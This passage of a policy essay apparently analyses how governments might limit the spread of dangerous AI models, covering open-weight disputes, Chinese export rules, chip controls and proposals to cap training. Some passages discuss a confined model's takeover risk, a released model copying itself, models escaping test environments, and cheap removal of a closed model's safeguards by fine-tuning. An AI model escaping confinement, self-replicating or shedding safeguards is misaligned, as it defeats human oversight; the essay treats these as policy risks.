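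In this second case, today's dangerous ability spreads sooner, but the next one stays private longer. The advantage lasts only as long as the leader can keep its methods and models to itself. If followers can train on its models' answers or steal its research, they speed up too.

AI could also help defenders, for example by finding and repairing software flaws faster. But a model can't make a hospital replace its equipment twice as quickly, and vaccine trials still take time. If the lag shrinks to three months, defences that depend on new equipment or trials will fall further behind, even if software gets safer.

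Using a private model to extend the lead also raises the risk from that copy. To do useful research, the model needs a large share of the developer's chips, access to the developer's code and permission to run experiments for long periods. Granting all this relaxes the model's confinement in the place where Cotra thinks a takeover would begin. In the invented example, it raises the copy's yearly risk from 1% to 10% and gains the developer a few more months before the others catch up.

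## Can the spread of dangerous models be limited?

Governments can probably delay the spread of a dangerous model by months, perhaps by years, but no current proposal would recover weights that somebody has already published. Some proposals would limit the release of finished models, while others would limit the supply of chips or the training of dangerous models. Acting earlier leaves fewer copies to contain, but it means deciding when people know less about the model and restricting many developers who would have done no harm.

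### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

Soon after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, some American officials reportedly considered banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Tech Policy Press describes the threatened measures as retaliation for alleged distillation of American models.

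In Anthropic's statement of 27 July, Dario Amodei replied to the letter. He agreed with the signatories that open weights give more people access to AI, strengthen competition and let customers control what they use. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that wide access would help attackers more in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

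Amodei also said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using open-weight models wouldn't stop the people he worried about, since criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate US companies. His greatest fear was an authoritarian government that builds the world's most powerful model and uses it for conquest or repression. Such a government could train the model in secret and give it only to its army and secret police, so rules about publishing weights wouldn't affect it.

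Like Anthropic, Nvidia had money at stake, since it sells chips to people who run their own models. OpenAI, which has itself published an open-weight model, said Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. OpenAI didn't explain how the framework would work.

### Testing models before release

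Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, instead of a ban. Testers would check a model for hacking ability, biological risks and signs that it pursues goals of its own. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

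The release of an open-weight model can't be undone, so a test the day before release is worth much more than one a month later. But somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and Axios noted in July that the United States had no detailed safety standards even for its own models. Anthropic and OpenAI also disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that didn't comply. The version OpenAI endorsed had neither provision.

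Tests before release also don't cover models that nobody plans to release, such as the research model behind the attack on Hugging Face. A thief could steal such a model before any regulator had seen it. A rule that also applied to internal use would cover more, but inspectors would then need regular access to the developers' laboratories.

The biggest gap is abroad, because an American testing law can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model's weights online. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons because they threaten China too. This is plausible, since a pandemic could spread across borders. Cooperation on hacking is less plausible, because governments hack each other and may not want an outside tester to measure that ability.

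### China's draft export rules

China has proposed its own controls on the release of models. On 16 October 2026 its ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The government would prohibit the export of some and require a licence for others.

The licence requirement would cover the weights of leading models, along with key snapshots, source code and methods for training them. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter that analysed the draft in detail, explains that a model needs to meet only one of these criteria:

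- It took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on public measures, such as overall performance, amount of use, safety or training efficiency.

As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first criterion of 10^26 operations of training computation, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Many Chinese models use only a small part of their weights for each token, which keeps their training computation low. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

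Kimi K3 exceeds two trillion parameters, as do three other Chinese models that ChinaTalk lists. But developers could stay just below the limit, and a smaller model might be enough. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. Z.ai probably had commercial reasons for this, but such a model would still fall below the limit.

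The top-ten criterion could still cover such a model, but it is the vaguest of the three because rankings disagree and the draft doesn't specify which ones count. It is also relative, so if every model became twice as good at hacking, the eleventh-best would be more dangerous than before but still fall outside it.

The draft would also ban the export of AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments and copying itself, according to Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville asks whether the rest of the scheme will be more than paperwork. The ministries propose automatic licences for open-source releases, and Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* describes the procedure as "immediate approval upon filing".

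China's commerce ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control and keep dangerous technology from "non-state actors or malicious entities", according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. ChinaTalk thinks the proposed export controls on leading models are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property. The motive would affect which exports the government refuses. An official protecting trade secrets might approve exporting the weights of a dangerous model if its design is already well known.

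China's draft export controls leave two large gaps. Technology that is already public is exempt, so laboratories have an incentive to publish before the rules become final. And according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the ministry said that selling access through an app or a programming interface wouldn't count as exporting the model. That seems right if the aim is to stop the weights from spreading, but customers could still distill the model by training another one on its outputs.

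### After the consultation

The consultation ended on 15 November. Two days later Global Times, a state newspaper, defended the draft as routine and not aimed at any particular country. The ministries don't appear to have published a final list by early December. On 1 December the law firm Yulchon still wrote, in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), that the final scope would be settled after the comment period.

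One part has applied since 16 October and requires exporters to register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad, including when the transfer had already begun by that date. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list with such a requirement. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says that which activities exporters must register is still unsettled.

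Beijing can now learn about some releases in advance and may soon be able to refuse them. If it started refusing them, the best open-weight models would come from American and other developers, who in early December were about three months further behind the closed leaders than Moonshot was. If it approves every release immediately, the rules will have almost no effect on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

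### Can export controls work on a public file?

The United States has tried controlling models too. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included export controls on the weights of some closed models, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the category for weights. By then China had proposed a similar category.

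American officials can still act against a particular model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly disabled both models for all its customers. Khawam (2026) describes this case in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* and argues that export controls can still reduce those risks if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

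The directive worked because Anthropic was running both models itself. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but a model shared by torrent doesn't go through customs. Governments could still pressure companies that host a public model for others, but that would inconvenience ordinary customers more than a criminal who runs the model on 16 rented GPUs.

Just Security raises a different problem with export controls on open models. Developers would have to identify users before giving them the weights, and a model that requires an identity check to download is no longer really open. The controls would also do little about misuse at home, because domestic criminals could get the model without it being exported.

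That leaves the chips. Cutting off chips does nothing about a model that is already public, but it can delay the next one.

### The American rule on remote access to chips

For years the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers legally avoided this restriction by renting the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent such rentals.

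Under the interim final rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips need an American licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. This equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

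A company can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips for one purpose and later rents them to a Chinese customer. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that operators already providing such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and that officials will consider each request separately.

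If each H100 chip performs 10^15 operations a second at full speed and training uses 40% of that, 750 chips would perform roughly 3 × 10^17 operations a second during training.

| Training computation | Example | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 operations | DeepSeek's updated R1 (2025) | 5 months |
| 2 × 10^25 operations | The largest released Chinese models | 2.1 years |
| 10^26 operations | China's proposed threshold | 10.6 years |

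The limit is therefore low enough to hinder training a new leading model, although a company could still make something like R1. The limit barely restricts running a finished model. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, so a data centre under the threshold could still run Kimi K3 on more than 40 groups of 16 chips.

### Is the rule slowing anyone down?

There are early signs that it might. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 and that the new rule could push the model into 2027. Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. If it loses all of them, it expects the usual six months between major releases to become a year or more, because it couldn't find enough capacity in China. Kimi K4 might then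 arrive around the middle of 2027.

These accounts all come from unnamed sources within weeks of the rule taking effect. A company with a late product may also have an incentive to blame Washington. One source attributed part of Z.ai's delay to American laboratories' better defences against distillation, which began before the rule. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation and credits changes to the model's design.

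Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation slow the smaller updates between major models, because developers use other models' answers in the later stages of training. He said limits on rented chips slow the huge initial training runs.

If these restrictions worked as intended, they would delay the public's access to dangerous models. If Moonshot were the only developer publishing leading models, doubling the interval between its releases from six months to twelve would add three months to the average wait for the next one. But other developers publish them too. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that other Chinese developers depend less on overseas data centres. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on domestic chips, and Triolo thinks it will be clear in 2027 whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

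Smuggling is another way to evade chip controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, seven times the new threshold.

Barnett wants governments to make chips easier to find before they need to control them. New chips could report their location and stop working if someone disables that function. Small buyers could rent chips in large data centres instead of owning them. He thinks new chips are much easier to track than old ones because only a few factories make nearly all advanced chips. Gomes proposes adding hardware that can prove which program it is running, so an inspector could check a data centre without reading its customers' data. Neither idea helps much with chips people already own.

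### Barnett's case for acting before training

Chip controls slow everyone's training, including that of harmless models. Barnett's more specific proposal is that governments should be able to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, because prevention is far easier than containing a model that already exists. His argument depends on three facts about finished models.

Running a model takes much less hardware than training one, so it is harder to prevent. Inspectors trying to prevent training would have to watch clusters of thousands of chips, which are expensive and mostly in a few known places, but to stop people from running a finished model, they would have to find every cluster of a few dozen chips.

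Nobody knows how to prove that a model is gone. Suppose two governments agree to delete a dangerous model that one of them has trained. Inspectors could watch technicians wipe 5,000 servers and still not know whether another copy was on a drive in a safe. Secure logs of every copy wouldn't prove it either. Barnett notes that someone might recover weights from physical signals the hardware gives off, and a developer could do this to its own machines much more easily than an outside spy could. Both governments would therefore have reason to keep a copy.

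Release is also almost impossible to reverse. If the released model could obtain computing power and copy itself without human help, governments might consider desperate measures. Barnett cites a RAND report that examined shutting down the global internet and destroying electronics with nuclear-style electromagnetic pulses from high altitude. Even these measures might fail because some data centres are shielded.

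Barnett therefore prefers a limit on training. States would ban training runs above a certain amount of computation, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and inspect each other to check compliance. People could go on using existing models, so the plan would sacrifice less than a general halt. He cites the START treaties as a precedent for the inspections, since they let the United States and the Soviet Union monitor each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

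The limit would weaken over time. By the calculation above, 750 H100s perform about 10^25 operations in a year. If training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today, a cluster of that size could do it within a year once better methods cut the requirement to a tenth. That reduction would take about two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or seven months if it improves sixtyfold a year. Developers are also learning to train one model across many separate sites, which would make small clusters more useful.

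Barnett proposes lowering the limit as methods improve and restricting some of the research that improves them. Governments might keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. That is a lot to ask of a free society, and he doesn't claim that governments would accept it now. For now, he recommends only that governments track chips, learn what developers are building and start talking to each other, so that they could impose a limit later if they decided they needed one.

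### Can anyone recognise a dangerous model before it exists?

To ban only dangerous models, governments would have to know which ones will be dangerous before anyone trains them. Barnett concedes that nobody knows what abilities a system will have before it is trained, and that governments may learn where the threshold for danger was only after a model has crossed it.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor substitute for that knowledge. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October 2026. A ban on models above that level would have allowed GLM-5.2, despite its hacking ability. DeepSeek's R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index with roughly an eighth of the computation, so a fixed limit could ban one model and allow another that is equally capable.

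A lower training limit would block a larger number of dangerous models, but also many more harmless ones. A limit of 10^25 operations would rule out training another model as large as the biggest that Chinese developers have released, whether it was good at hacking or only at translation.

Developers could instead proceed in small steps. They might train a model with twice the computation of the last one, test it thoroughly, and take the next step only if it was clearly safe. This requires only that models don't become dangerous all at once. But some of the largest jumps yet in models' hacking ability came in April 2026. Testing snapshots of a model during training would help, but a dangerous snapshot is already a file that someone can copy.

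Without better forecasts, governments can only limit all large training runs and accept losing some useful models. Barnett recommends that they prepare early rather than wait for clear warnings, which may come too late. Governments can later relax a limit that is too strict, but if a loose limit lets somebody publish a dangerous model, they can't take it back.

That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how much caution is needed. The same reasoning would support a ban on training a slightly better spelling checker if anybody seriously thought it might be catastrophic. The argument also depends on governments relaxing the limit, and an agency with inspectors in every large data centre might find reasons to keep them there.

 

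### What restrictions on open models would cost

Open-weight models are useful to people who couldn't train their own. Governments, universities, start-ups and public-interest organisations that can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed models adapt open ones to local languages and laws, according to Just Security. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can change and study an open model much more freely than a closed one.

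The benefit of open models may be largest in poorer countries. Gomes cites a count of only 39 countries with public cloud data centres, of which only 30 offered GPUs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. A government elsewhere can download a small open model and run it on ordinary servers. Otherwise it has to send its citizens' data to a foreign company. That company may raise its prices or suddenly lose permission to serve the country, as happened with Anthropic in June.

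Limiting the spread of models could also concentrate power. If only a few companies and two governments control the best models, they decide who may use them and for what. Supporters of open weights see the loss of control that worries Amodei as an advantage, because no single company can cut anyone off. People discussing confinement can easily overlook the risk of concentrated power, which remains even when a model is perfectly confined, because the model can still do a great deal for the people who give it tasks.

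Restrictions by one country may also only change where the models come from. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. American rules would then have less influence over which models people use.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called open models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they slow AI progress by discouraging investment in leading models. The International Center for Law & Economics reports this view but rejects it. If Ball is right, people who want more time to prepare have a reason to favor open weights, which would spread existing abilities faster but delay new ones.

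### Do restrictions push people out of sight?

Gomes also argues that restricting access without offering an alternative moves risky activity to places where nobody can watch it. People who can't use a model legally may turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers or smuggled chips. A government would then see less of what they do, and the public might be no safer.

His evidence for displacement is real but indirect. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said that their organisations had evidence or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But an office worker who secretly uses a chatbot to write a report is very different from a criminal looking for a dangerous model. The smuggling cases are more relevant because they show that buyers will break the law to get chips, though they don't show how many others gave up or made do with less.

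Restrictions can also work even if some people evade them. If a dangerous model is available only from a criminal forum, many less capable people won't find it, though a skilled gang will. Gomes's argument is most convincing for ordinary models, where most users are harmless and a ban mainly makes them harder to see. It is weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, since having even slightly fewer users might be worth making the rest harder to see.

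Gomes also points out that closed models have some of the same weaknesses. In one experiment, researchers spent less than $0.20 to remove a closed OpenAI model's safeguards by training it on ten examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. But OpenAI ran the service, so it could inspect the examples, refuse the job or withdraw the altered model.

One proposal is to keep weights widely available and put the controls into the chips instead. Governments would also need an international body somewhat like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. This might preserve most of the benefits of openness, but replacing older chips would take years, and a chip that reports what its owner is running raises privacy concerns.

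### Would American law allow it?

In the United States, a law that requires permission to publish weights might violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections even so.

In the 1990s, the American government restricted the export of encryption software, and programmers who wanted to publish their code sued. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The ruling is a partial precedent for model weights, which are a harder case because nobody can read a trillion numbers and understand what they express, as a programmer can with source code. However, researchers do study weights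 and publish altered versions of them to make a point.

Even if courts treated weights as speech, the government could probably still restrict some of them. It would need a strong reason, and judges would be more likely to uphold a narrow rule for models that had failed a test for biological weapons than a ban on all models above two trillion parameters. American courts have also long required that officials who license speech decide quickly and that applicants can challenge the decision in court, so a year-long review would be hard to defend.

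The free-speech objection is much weaker against controls on chips, and it doesn't protect someone who steals a model. It also doesn't bind China, whose laboratories publish many of the best open-weight models.

### Could better security encourage a race?

Protecting weights from theft might encourage countries to develop new models faster. Suppose being the only holder of a new model is worth $10 billion a month to a country. If its rival can steal the weights after one month, finishing first is worth $10 billion. If the rival instead needs six months to train an equal model, finishing first is worth $60 billion. Better security therefore widens the gap between winning and losing, which gives both countries more reason to hurry. Chip controls and defences against distillation would have the same effect if they lengthened the winner's lead.

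A longer lead also gives the leader more time to be careful. A developer six months ahead can spend three months on testing and still finish first, which is impossible with a lead of one month. Whether it would do so depends on how much it fears the rival and whether it knows how far ahead it is. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Companies and governments were already racing to develop AI even though a capable state could probably defeat their security, so poor security evidently isn't enough to discourage them. Leaving weights easy to steal would also be a poor way to discourage racing, because every theft adds a holder who may not confine its copy.
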